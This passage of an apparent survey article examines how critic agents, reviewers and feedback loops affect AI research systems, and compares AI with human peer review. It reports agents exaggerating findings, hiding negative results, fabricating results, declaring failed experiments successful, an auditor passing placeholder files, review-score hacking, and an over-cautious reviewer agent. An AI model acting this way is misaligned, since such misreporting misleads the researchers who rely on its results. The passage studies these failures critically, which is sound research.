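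Feedback worked best for removing invented references. Most of the models couldn't even adjust the length when told to. When the researchers changed the preferred style before the third draft, two more rounds did not restore the original scores.

These results are less worrying because the feedback is sometimes wrong. In a preliminary test, the model that checked citations was correct on 82% of 50 examples. A section cites nearly 15 papers on average, so if the checker wrongly rejected just 10% of good citations, independently of each other, it would fail about 79% of sections whose citations were all good. Some of the failures may therefore be the critic's mistakes, and a writer that revises in response to a false complaint can make a correct sentence worse.

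To check their evaluation against human judgment, the researchers had ten experts each compare pairs of drafts over three rounds. On citation consistency, the more accurate version of the system matched the experts' judgments 78% of the time, compared with 53% for an existing judge model. This agreement makes the evaluation useful for ranking drafts, but doesn't establish that each complaint is correct.

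The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may follow feedback much better. The consistency requirement involves some reasoning, since a critic has to decide whether one text supports another. The other requirements are mostly about completeness and preference.

### Removing the reviewers from a psychology system

The direct way to measure a critic's contribution is to remove the critic. Story2Proposal's developers did not try this, but Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) did in *Closing the empirical loop*, using a system that designs psychology studies, analyses the data and writes the papers. Its experiment had 288 participants, recruited online. The system combined several models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

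The researchers took the reviewer agents out of one stage at a time and reran a study three times for each stage:

| Stage without reviewers | Complete failures | Partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Analysis | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Figures and tables | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Write-up | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Half of the 12 runs failed at least partly, where a partial failure meant missing sections, tables or figures. This suggests that the reviewers help the system finish a paper.

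With three runs per stage, though, chance could explain much of the result. If the reviewers made no difference, all three complete failures would still fall among the 12 runs without reviewers about a third of the time. In a separate test, the researchers reran a study five times with the reviewers, and all five runs reached the same broad conclusions.

The remaining outputs give some hints about how the reviewers affected reasoning. Without the methods reviewer, the system checked fewer of its modelling assumptions. Without the analysis reviewer, it used much smaller samples and ran separate regressions for different rotation angles when a nested model would have been more suitable. Removing the write-up reviewer mainly led to weaker prose and a narrower set of references.

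Even with all the reviewers, experts found interpretations unsupported by the data in two of the three papers. One of these also had unnecessary separate correlations across rotation angles, a fault similar to the one that appeared without the analysis reviewer. The reviewers probably made such problems less common but didn't reliably prevent them.

### Code checks before model critics

ScientistCrew, released in November 2026, reduces the number of decisions that model critics have to make. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) describe a system of 30 agents that pass each other files in fixed formats, with ordinary code checking each file before the next stage begins. If a file fails a check, the system returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the reason it failed, for up to two rounds of fixes.

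The code checks whatever it can. It recalculates every number from the raw results, confirms that quotations appear in their sources, and rejects the word "significant" if the p-value is 0.05 or higher. Model critics, called auditors, judge the rest, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence. Code then confirms that each complaint quotes a sentence from the draft and that the revision changes every sentence an auditor flags. This enforces acceptance of the auditors' feedback much better than Story2Proposal's contract does, although a changed sentence may still be wrong.

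The system keeps a ledger of every claim the paper may make, with each claim's evidence and scope. In the planning example, code could check the numbers, but it could restrict the causal claim only if an agent had already recorded that the study did not assign plans.

The checks stopped 85 errors in five real runs, and layout problems were the largest group. To test the auditors, the researchers planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in one finished paper. The auditors flagged all of them in each of three repetitions, with two false alarms among 57 checks of untouched claims. However, the test included only six different exaggerated claims, all in one paper, and a critic with a true detection rate of about 60% would catch all six roughly one time in twenty.

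A manual audit of five finished papers gave less favorable results. Two people checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, in a paper by a single agent. Exaggerated claims were more common. For example, one ScientistCrew abstract made a claim about "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only logistic regression. ScientistCrew and a single Claude Code agent each averaged 1.5 errors per paper on the two tasks they both attempted, although ScientistCrew used about ninety times as many output tokens.

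The ledger contributed to this because it contained a supported claim about logistic regression. Once the auditor had linked the sentence to that claim, it accepted the sentence's broader wording. The same auditor flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the ledger.

Nguyen and Bagci then added rules that make the system list what a study did not test. They didn't rerun the whole system with individual components removed, but they compared three versions of the claim check on the same five papers:

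| Claim check | Exaggerated claims caught | Acceptable sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Auditor with the new rules | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |
| Code alone, using the auditor's list of limits | 2 of 5 | 12 of 173 |

The new rules caught one more claim, but the researchers wrote them after seeing the mistakes, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers. Most of the flags under the new rules were also false, since people had accepted 21 of the 25 flagged sentences (84%). An unnecessary edit may be harmless, but a system that weakened every flagged sentence would also weaken many correct ones.

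ScientistCrew's AI reviewers gave its main test paper 4.5 out of 10 both before and after revision. Most of their objections were to the study itself, such as its use of only two small datasets, and rewriting can't fix those problems. If the system had been required to keep revising until the paper scored 8, it would have either reached its limit on rounds or raised the score without better evidence.

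### Training a writer on a reviewer's score

Some developers train the writing model on the critic's preferences. For *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trained a reviewer model on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. This model's error in predicting paper scores was 26.89% lower than individual human reviewers' error.

The writing model then produced three papers from each list of references. The reviewer model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers formed a training pair. For the preferred paper y⁺ and the rejected paper y⁻, both written from references x, the main part of the training loss was

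−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here π is the probability that the writing model gives to a paper, |y| is the paper's length, β sets the scale, γ is the margin by which the preferred paper should win, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes papers like y⁺ more likely and papers like y⁻ less likely. The loss uses only the reviewer's ranking, so the writer would learn from a preference for confident prose just as it would from a preference for better logic.

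In simulated peer review, the resulting papers scored 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. But Weng and colleagues state clearly that, to save time, they had the model invent the experimental results instead of running experiments. The score might partly reflect coherent reasoning, since an invented result can still support the conclusion drawn from it, but it isn't evidence that any of the findings are true.

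A high review score can mislead even without such training. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that achieved a much higher AI-reviewer score than earlier systems, but it also lists review-score hacking among the risks identified during development.

### Reasoning, form and preference

The experiments measured quite different kinds of improvement:

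| Experiment | Outcome measured | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Human ratings of essays | Preference, and form for grammar |
| Liu and colleagues, without self-review | A model's rubric score | Completeness and consistency |
| Huang and colleagues, proposal review | Attempts and flagged issues | Completeness and fidelity to the source |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | Citation support, omissions and style | Citation accuracy, completeness and preference |
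| Wehr and colleagues, without reviewers | Failed runs and described differences | Completeness, with some evidence about reasoning |
| Nguyen and Bagci, claim audits | Exaggerated claims flagged | Reasoning about the scope of claims |
| Weng and colleagues | Simulated review score | A reviewer model's overall preference |

The claim audits come closest to testing whether critics detect weak scientific reasoning, but they measured only whether the auditor noticed it. In the planted-error test, the researchers reran only the auditor's stage, so no writer tried to repair the six exaggerated claims. None of these experiments measured what share of unsupported conclusions a feedback loop finds and correctly repairs.

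## Observed failures in research agents' reports

Tests with planted errors show what critics can detect, but not how often research agents draw unsupported conclusions on their own. Several teams have studied this by classifying the failures in agents' ordinary runs. Their results suggest that unsupported conclusions are very common, but the percentages are easy to misread, and language models did much of the classifying.

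### 800 runs on 100 research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. In 70 of the tasks, an agent received the state of knowledge and an open question, but not the paper's method or findings. The other 30 had a measurable target. The agents' models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each agent attempted every task once, from the first idea to a written report and a review of that report.

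To build the coding scheme, experts read complete runs, noted every failure they saw, and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. Three experts then labelled 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5 judged all 800 runs. It could read the code, logs and data files and rerun calculations, so it could compare a report with what the research agent had done. A second pass matched each problem the judge found to one of the patterns, or to none. This gave 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, where a failure is one pattern occurring in one run.

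### What the 33.5% counts

Fei and colleagues sort the failure patterns into four categories by cause. The largest, "Scientific Integrity & Alignment", accounts for 33.5% of all recorded failures. They say these failures typically produce a well-structured report whose plausible numbers come from an invalid method.

The 33.5% is a share of failures, not the share of reports with an invalid method. At least 78.1% of runs have a failure in this category, because overclaiming, one of its patterns, affects that many.

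The category is also a mixture. Adding up the published counts, about 42% of its failures are shortcuts in the method, such as testing a model on data that the agent made up. Another 38% or so are reporting problems, such as hiding negative results. Conclusions that don't follow from the experiment's output, the failure closest to weak scientific reasoning, belong to a different category altogether. The shares of runs are more useful:

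| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a severe flaw in its own review and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerated findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| A conclusion did not follow from the experiment's output | 77.5% |
| The test was circular or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent's review missed a fatal flaw | 62.8% |
| The analysis acknowledged contrary evidence but the conclusion ignored it | 60.8% |

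Experts can disagree about whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. In one run, an agent counted papers that combined three technologies. It found 29, compared with about 51 expected by chance, and concluded that researchers had studied the three in isolation. The judge objected that papers on narrow topics tend to cluster anyway. But that clustering is arguably what "in isolation" means, so some experts would probably side with the agent.

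Stronger models invented fewer results. The judge found fabricated results in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two Claude models, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. But it found overclaiming in 86 of Opus 4.8's runs, more than for any other model except one. If this pattern holds for newer models, their reports will increasingly contain real numbers with overstated conclusions, which checks of structure and arithmetic can't catch.

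### Flaws that agents wrote down and kept

One agent studied whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. The abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variance, although the agent noted that over 60% is typical.

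In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" because the baseline was almost certainly broken. It could have retrained the network or added a trivial forecast for comparison, but it did neither and left the abstract unchanged.

In a chemistry task, Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a system favoured one of two mirror-image forms. Its main model gave an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol, and its control gave exactly zero. In its review, the agent noted that the control would give zero regardless of the chemistry, because it sampled identical arrangements for both forms. Individual energies also varied by about 9 kcal/mol, and one random seed reversed the result. The agent still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the benchmark's automatic grader gave the run full marks.

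A third agent, running on GLM-5.2, tested whether a component that combines text with other data improves predictions. It built the dataset itself and acknowledged in its review that the design might have left almost nothing for the component to detect. It still concluded that the component was not important.

In all three cases the agent recorded the flaw, but nothing made it change the claim. ProReviewer failed slightly earlier, when it logged inconsistencies but left them out of its review. For the invented passage about planning, the equivalent would be to admit in the limitations section that the agent chose when to plan, but still promise a 27-point gain in the abstract.

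Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could reject a report until either the result or the claim changes, but they did not test this. ScientistCrew already enforces a similar rule.

### Reasons to discount the 82.5%

This sort of self-criticism was part of the agents' instructions. After finishing the report, an agent had to reread it as a sceptical reviewer and append a section naming its weakest point. Agents were also instructed to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak, but the review step included no explicit instruction to revise the report. An agent that followed the instructions would therefore often criticise a claim in the appended section and leave the claim itself unchanged.

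The judge's instructions and the software checks on its output probably also raised the failure counts. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and was warned that agents frequently name their main defect and then keep the finding. Software normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28 problems, or with fewer than three about the agent's self-review. After a rejection, the next attempt had to contain at least five more problems. The requirements were looser for runs with little to assess.

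In the 50 runs that people had labelled, about 85% of the judge's labels matched a human label, and the judge found about 81% of the failures that people had labelled. If 15% of the judge's labels for unfixed flaws were wrong, around 70% of runs would still contain an unfixed flaw. But the 85% is an average over all the patterns, and Fei and colleagues don't report a figure for each one. They say they are less confident in the category that includes unfixed flaws, because it requires judging the agent's thinking.

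The exact figure is doubtful, but the cases are easy to verify from the quoted reports, and the pattern would be rare only if the figure were very far off.

### Ignored evidence in eight domains

A weak report may start with weak reasoning during the research. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed how agents used evidence before reaching an answer. It covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

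In a sample of apparently 626 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related steps, for example a hypothesis to the test that addressed it. This produced a graph of each run, in which certain patterns of links count as good or bad reasoning. A hypothesis with no link to a test counts as an untested claim, and evidence with no link to a later step counts as ignored.

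By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the sampled runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. The models differed considerably:

| Share of sampled runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
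| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The last row, which averages about 18%, is a better guide to how often agents held on to refuted beliefs. Subtracting the 26% from 100% doesn't give that rate, because many of the remaining runs may not have produced any contrary evidence. In one run where an agent held on to a refuted belief, its proposed molecule should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

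The 68% is also less serious than it sounds, because a run counts even if the agent leaves only one observation unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, so it had the most chances to leave a result unused. But in one of the more serious cases, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, then ignored the list and guessed.

Scores based on the final answer don't detect these failures, because an agent that looks up or guesses the right answer gets the same score as one that reached it by testing. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of runs) in domains that mainly required following a known procedure, where the best agents had near-perfect scores on the guided tasks. In domains that required testing hypotheses, the rate was 60% and scores were much lower. The higher rate may be partly harmless, because a routine procedure produces many outputs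 that need no response.

### Links that the coding could miss

The method of drawing links probably inflates the rate of ignored evidence, because a missing link can make evidence look ignored when the agent did use it. The labelling model received 20 messages at a time, so it could not link a result to its use 25 messages later. Its instructions also required it to leave out any link it was unsure about.

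Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts check 25 of the runs. The experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. They were apparently judging labels the model had already produced, so their agreement is good evidence that the links it drew were reasonable, but much weaker evidence about the ones it left out.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs after contrary evidence. The main results and the appendix table give 41% of runs, but the appendix text gives 4%.

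The researchers conclude that better software around the model can't repair these failures. They base this on a statistical model in which the base model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. However, they compared only two simple set-ups for calling tools, neither of which included an independent critic, so we can't tell from this result what effect a critic would have.

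Another of their experiments gives some reason to use a critic with a fresh context. They started new runs from the history of failed ones. In the two hypothesis-testing domains where they tried this, agents that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. The bad reasoning may have anchored them, although an agent that takes over so late has little left to try.

### When the critic is wrong or checks only the files

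*Agon* describes failures recorded during about three months of the system's use. Model reviewers checked the system's ideas, but its robotics experiments had no auditor until May 31, 2026. The paper gives no failure rates, but some cases show how critics and writers can fail together.

In one type of case, the agent in charge of the science wrote that "the hypothesis is confirmed" over results statistically indistinguishable from noise. It treated a short trial of five episodes as a finished result. In another experiment, run before the system had an auditor, it reported learning because the training loss had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the robot's success rate was still zero. A reader needs no specialist knowledge to see the problem with the second claim, but the agent relied on a summary that looked like progress and did not check the raw logs.

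Agon's reviewer tended to be too cautious, giving low scores to ideas that would probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The agent that refined the ideas accepted every criticism without checking it. Once, the reviewer read only the abstract of an earlier paper and wrongly reported that the paper conflicted with the proposed idea. The refiner changed the idea in response, and after several rounds a distinctive proposal had become a safe benchmark study.

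This is the opposite of the failure in the building forecast, where an agent ignored a correct criticism. Requiring the writer to act on every criticism would fix the forecast's abstract but make Agon's refiner worse. The system has to check the criticism as well as the draft, as the controlled tests of revision also suggest.

Before Agon could write a robotics paper, it had to show that six key measurements passed a threshold for statistical significance. An auditor agent cleared the project for writing after confirming that the result folders existed and held the right number of files, but it did not open the files. More than thirty of them contained placeholders instead of results, and the system drafted a manuscript around results that did not exist.

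The developers later gave the same project folder to a single model and asked it only to decide the next step. It opened the files and found that the project had not met the requirements. So a current model could detect the failure, at least in this one case. Agon itself wrote the appendix containing this account, which calls for some caution given the failures it describes.

### Four attempts to write a paper

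*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with a pipeline of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

The agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious signs that an experiment had failed. They also drifted from the planned method when the implementation became difficult, which can leave a report describing an experiment they did not run. Agon's list uses similar names for several of the same failures, so the two lists may not be independent. Four attempts can show that a failure happens but are too few to estimate how often.

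### What a separate critic might have caught

The judge in Fei and colleagues' diagnosis was a model critic, so its results are evidence of what such critics can find. With access to all the files, it found 81% of the failures that human experts had labelled. The same model found 64% when it received only the transcript and had to answer in a single call. Access to the files probably explains part of the gap, but the judge also had detailed instructions and could take 90 minutes or more per run.

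A critic inside a writing system would usually have less information than the judge, which could consult reference answers where they existed. Many of the failures can't be detected from the report alone. In one run on the history of heredity research, the report described a cross-check of 44 passages that the code never carried out, and a language-model grader gave it full marks. A critic that reads only the text could still object to an exaggerated conclusion, but it couldn't tell that a plausible step had never been carried out.

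These failure rates can't be applied to other systems, because all eight agents reviewed their own work under the same prompt and a fixed time limit, and several newer models have appeared since. The rates depend just as much on how failures are counted. The human audit of ScientistCrew found an average of 1.5 errors per paper on two tasks, against about 16 failures per run here, but it covered far fewer kinds of problem.

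A human baseline would help to interpret these numbers. A judge that must find at least 28 problems would also find many in most published papers, just as most of Hamroun's models were harsh on articles from leading journals. Fei and colleagues built their tasks from published papers but don't report running the judge on those papers.

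## AI reviewers in use and compared with human reviewers

Several teams have compared AI reviewers with human reviewers, and the newest results mostly favour the AI reviewers. But most of these comparisons measure readers' preferences between reviews, and there is little data on how many flaws human reviewers catch.

### Claude against well-paid experts

The most favourable evidence comes from King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). To compare AI with human reviewers working under good conditions, they used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who work at other institutions and don't know who wrote the paper. The service pays them well and asks them to read the entire paper and write at least a page and a half of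 constructive comments.

Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of these reviews as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

The comparison includes all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten manuscripts had two). Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the anonymised manuscript, rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines, and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review, and a prompt that King and Worthington wrote for the task before any judging began.

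In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the pairs of reviews. It first decided from the paper alone which of seven areas were relevant: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times.

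The AI review that King and Worthington tested won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the judge's choice changed with the order of the reviews. Within each area, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

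King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), claims in the matched AI reviews were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). The AI reviews cited no invented sources.

Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when a model rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. These checks address the possibility that a model judge simply favors long reviews or machine-written prose.

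### Objections to the comparison

GPT-5.5 based its main ranking on the two reviews, without the manuscript. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because in a later check with the full manuscript it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 pairs and never ranked the human review higher in both presentation orders.

The editors had not read the manuscripts either, and nobody repeated their part of the test with the manuscripts provided. They could tell whether a criticism was specific and constructive, but not whether the review had missed the paper's main problem. There were also only 30 judgments, so even if they were all independent, the editors' true rate of preference for the AI reviews could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

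*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) raises further objections. Almost all the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and a model generated the dimensions of the comparison, though nobody checked whether people would have chosen similar ones. The last objection may be only partly right, since Dolan describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own and says the model chose which of them applied. Erz doesn't doubt that language models are excellent at reviewing, and uses them on his own drafts.

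King and Worthington disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer. This conflict of interest is unusual because their result makes the service's human reviews look worse than a model's.

Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 almost certainly wrote reviews of this kind of paper that readers find more useful than those of well-paid experts. But the experiment had no planted flaws, so it gives no detection rate for the model or the experts. The check of claims counted false statements in the reviews, but a review with none can still leave out the most serious problem. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

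### Two journals, two answers

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with conflicting results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) compared reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The AI reviews also focused less on interpretation and originality, according to a summary in *Just Ask the Model*. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgment.

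The other comparison, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro et al., 2026), used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and human reviewers without knowing who had written each one.

| Quality | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Balance | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Suggestions | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| Precision | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Conclusiveness | 1.93 | 1.78 |
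| Digestion | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Total | 13.20 | 11.35 |

The two teams' findings conflict less than they appear to, because the teams measured different things. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at which points the reviews raised, while Zancanaro and colleagues looked at the quality of the reviews. A review could be focused, balanced, precise and polite but still raise a narrow range of points. The fields and models also differed, so the choice of measures may explain only some of the disagreement.

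Results also depend on which human reviewer the AI is compared with. When Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) researchers had expert scientists judge the individual points in reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is far below the near-total success King and Worthington reported, but GPT-5.2 is an older model, and the best of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single one.

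Good comments don't guarantee a sensible verdict. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared initial decisions on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Human reviewers also reject sound papers for being unoriginal or unsuitable for the journal, so missed flaws don't account for the whole 71-point gap. Still, a writing system that relied on either chatbot's verdicts would almost never reject a draft. The models in Hamroun's study erred in the other direction and were mostly harsh on articles that leading journals had already published.

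### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried an AI reviewer on real submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

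It ran on a frontier model from the second half of 2025, in these steps:

1. Software converts the PDF to text, and the model receives both versions.
2. The model examines the paper in five stages, devoted to story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage receives the results of the earlier ones.
3. In the evaluations and correctness stages the model can run Python code, and in the significance stage it can search the web.
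4. The model combines its findings into a first review.
5. It criticises that review, looking for unsupported claims, missing details and inconsistencies with the paper, and then revises it.
6. Another critic checks the quality of the final review, and a person inspects any serious concerns.

Authors, reviewers and senior members of the programme committee could fill in a survey about each AI and human review. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the most for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, because the AI reviews were more prone to overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points),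 making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The mix of respondents may have biased the comparison toward AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are generally more annoyed by reviews than committee members are, the pooled averages make human reviews look worse than they should. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors. Participation was also voluntary.

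Among committee members, 46.6% said that the AI review raised problems a person would have struggled to spot, and 49.4% said that it missed things a person would probably have noticed. The same review can do both. In the written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking.

### Planted errors in AAAI papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a single prompt asking for a review, and with whichever of the five stages targeted the type of error planted.

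| Type of error | Single prompt | Targeted stage | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The complete system caught three quarters of the errors in the evaluations category, which is relevant to weak reasoning because it concerns whether a paper's tests are sufficient. This is a good result for an ordinary review, in which nobody told the model to look for a planted flaw. But Biswas and colleagues, unlike Xi and colleagues, did not remove the errors that a model found easily.

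The significance row shows the same weakness as ProReviewer. The targeted stage identified 82 of the 154 errors, but the final review identified only 69, so it omitted at least 13 errors that the targeted stage had found.

The comparison with a single prompt doesn't isolate the benefit of the stages, because the complete system also calls the model several times as often. The test only included reviews of damaged papers, so it doesn't show how often the same complaints would have appeared without the damage. No human reviewers took part, so we can't tell from the 63.9% whether the conference's human reviewers would have caught more or fewer of these errors.

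### Conceptual objections and explicit arguments

People and models may also tend to notice different things. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025 in *Beyond Human-Likeness*. They split each review into separate weaknesses and questions, and had a language model label every point using five existing frameworks. People checked a sample of the labels.

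One framework sorts weaknesses by the kind of knowledge they concern. Factual and procedural weaknesses are local problems, such as a missing detail or a badly described experiment. Conceptual weaknesses concern assumptions, interpretation, theoretical framing or the paper's contribution. Metacognitive weaknesses concern how well its authors understand its limits and its place in the field. Another framework records whether a criticism is a bare assertion or comes with evidence and reasons.

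Human reviewers more often identified the conceptual and metacognitive weaknesses and asked questions that pointed towards a revision. The models' reviews more often contained explicit arguments for their points, questions about underlying explanations, and connections between different parts of the paper.

The objection that the agent chose when to plan, made to the invented passage about planning, would count as conceptual because it concerns interpretation, and human reviewers seem to raise conceptual objections more often. But this class also includes remarks about originality and framing, and the labels describe what a criticism is about, not whether it is right. A well-argued complaint about a missing detail would get credit for its argument even if the detail hardly mattered.

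Yang and colleagues also tried an "expert" prompt on 600 papers. The prompt told the model to consider the importance of the problem and whether claims, methods and evidence fit together. It narrowed some of the gaps, but it mostly made the model connect parts of the paper and set out formal arguments even more than it already did. Zhang and Li's more specific grounding prompt changed their judges' behaviour much more.

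Language models may have helped write some of the human reviews. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that reviewers at ICLR 2024 and related conferences used language models for a substantial share of their reviews. If that continued in 2025, the real difference between people and models is probably larger than the measured one.

### How a preferred review can miss the main flaw

Suppose two reviewers read the paper containing the planning passage. An AI reviewer asks for confidence intervals, the number of runs in each programming language, a definition of "plan" and a clearer Figure 3, and gives a reason and a suggested fix for each. A human reviewer writes three sentences, and in one of them objects that the agent chose when to plan, so the paper must drop its causal claim.

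A judge who compares the reviews on methods, figures, communication and constructive suggestions will probably prefer the first, and an editor who hasn't read the paper might agree. The first review would also give the author more useful things to do, but the author would still publish a false conclusion after improving the figures.

A preference is also only relative, so one review can be preferred even when both miss a serious flaw. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of serious flaws and a human reviewer 27%, and their misses are independent, both miss 29% of the flaws (0.40 × 0.73). King and Worthington's result would look much the same whether Claude caught 90% of serious flaws or 30%, provided its reviews were consistently better in other ways.

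For the same reason, a low detection rate doesn't show that a critic is worse than a human reviewer. Hamroun's four models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws. Those rates would be mostly respectable if human reviewers caught a quarter of such flaws, but poor if they caught three quarters.

### How many planted errors people catch

One human detection rate is available for clinical trials. *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia, describes a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three trial papers without knowing that the papers contained deliberate methodological errors. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. This figure appears in the October 2026 preprint by Rust's team, which is also the primary source of news reports that GPT and Claude models catch more errors in medical studies than people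 do.

Rust's team gave the same papers to 15 models, which found between 53% and 96% of the errors. The often-quoted 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the second set of papers, trials published in 2026, for which there is no human figure. The fair comparison is therefore between the best model's 96% and the human reviewers' 27%, a gap of 69 percentage points. Gomenyuk reports that the models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review on average.

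Some of the gap may arise because reviewers who find a fatal error early may recommend rejection and stop there. They would score badly on a count of errors but would still have kept the paper out of the journal. King and Worthington say rapidPeer tries to prevent this habit, so its reviewers might do better than 27%, though nobody has tested them.

Journals also usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each independently caught 27% of the errors, together they would catch 61%, which is more than the weakest of the 15 models caught but far less than the best. In practice, reviewers would probably tend to miss the same errors, so together they would catch less than 61%.

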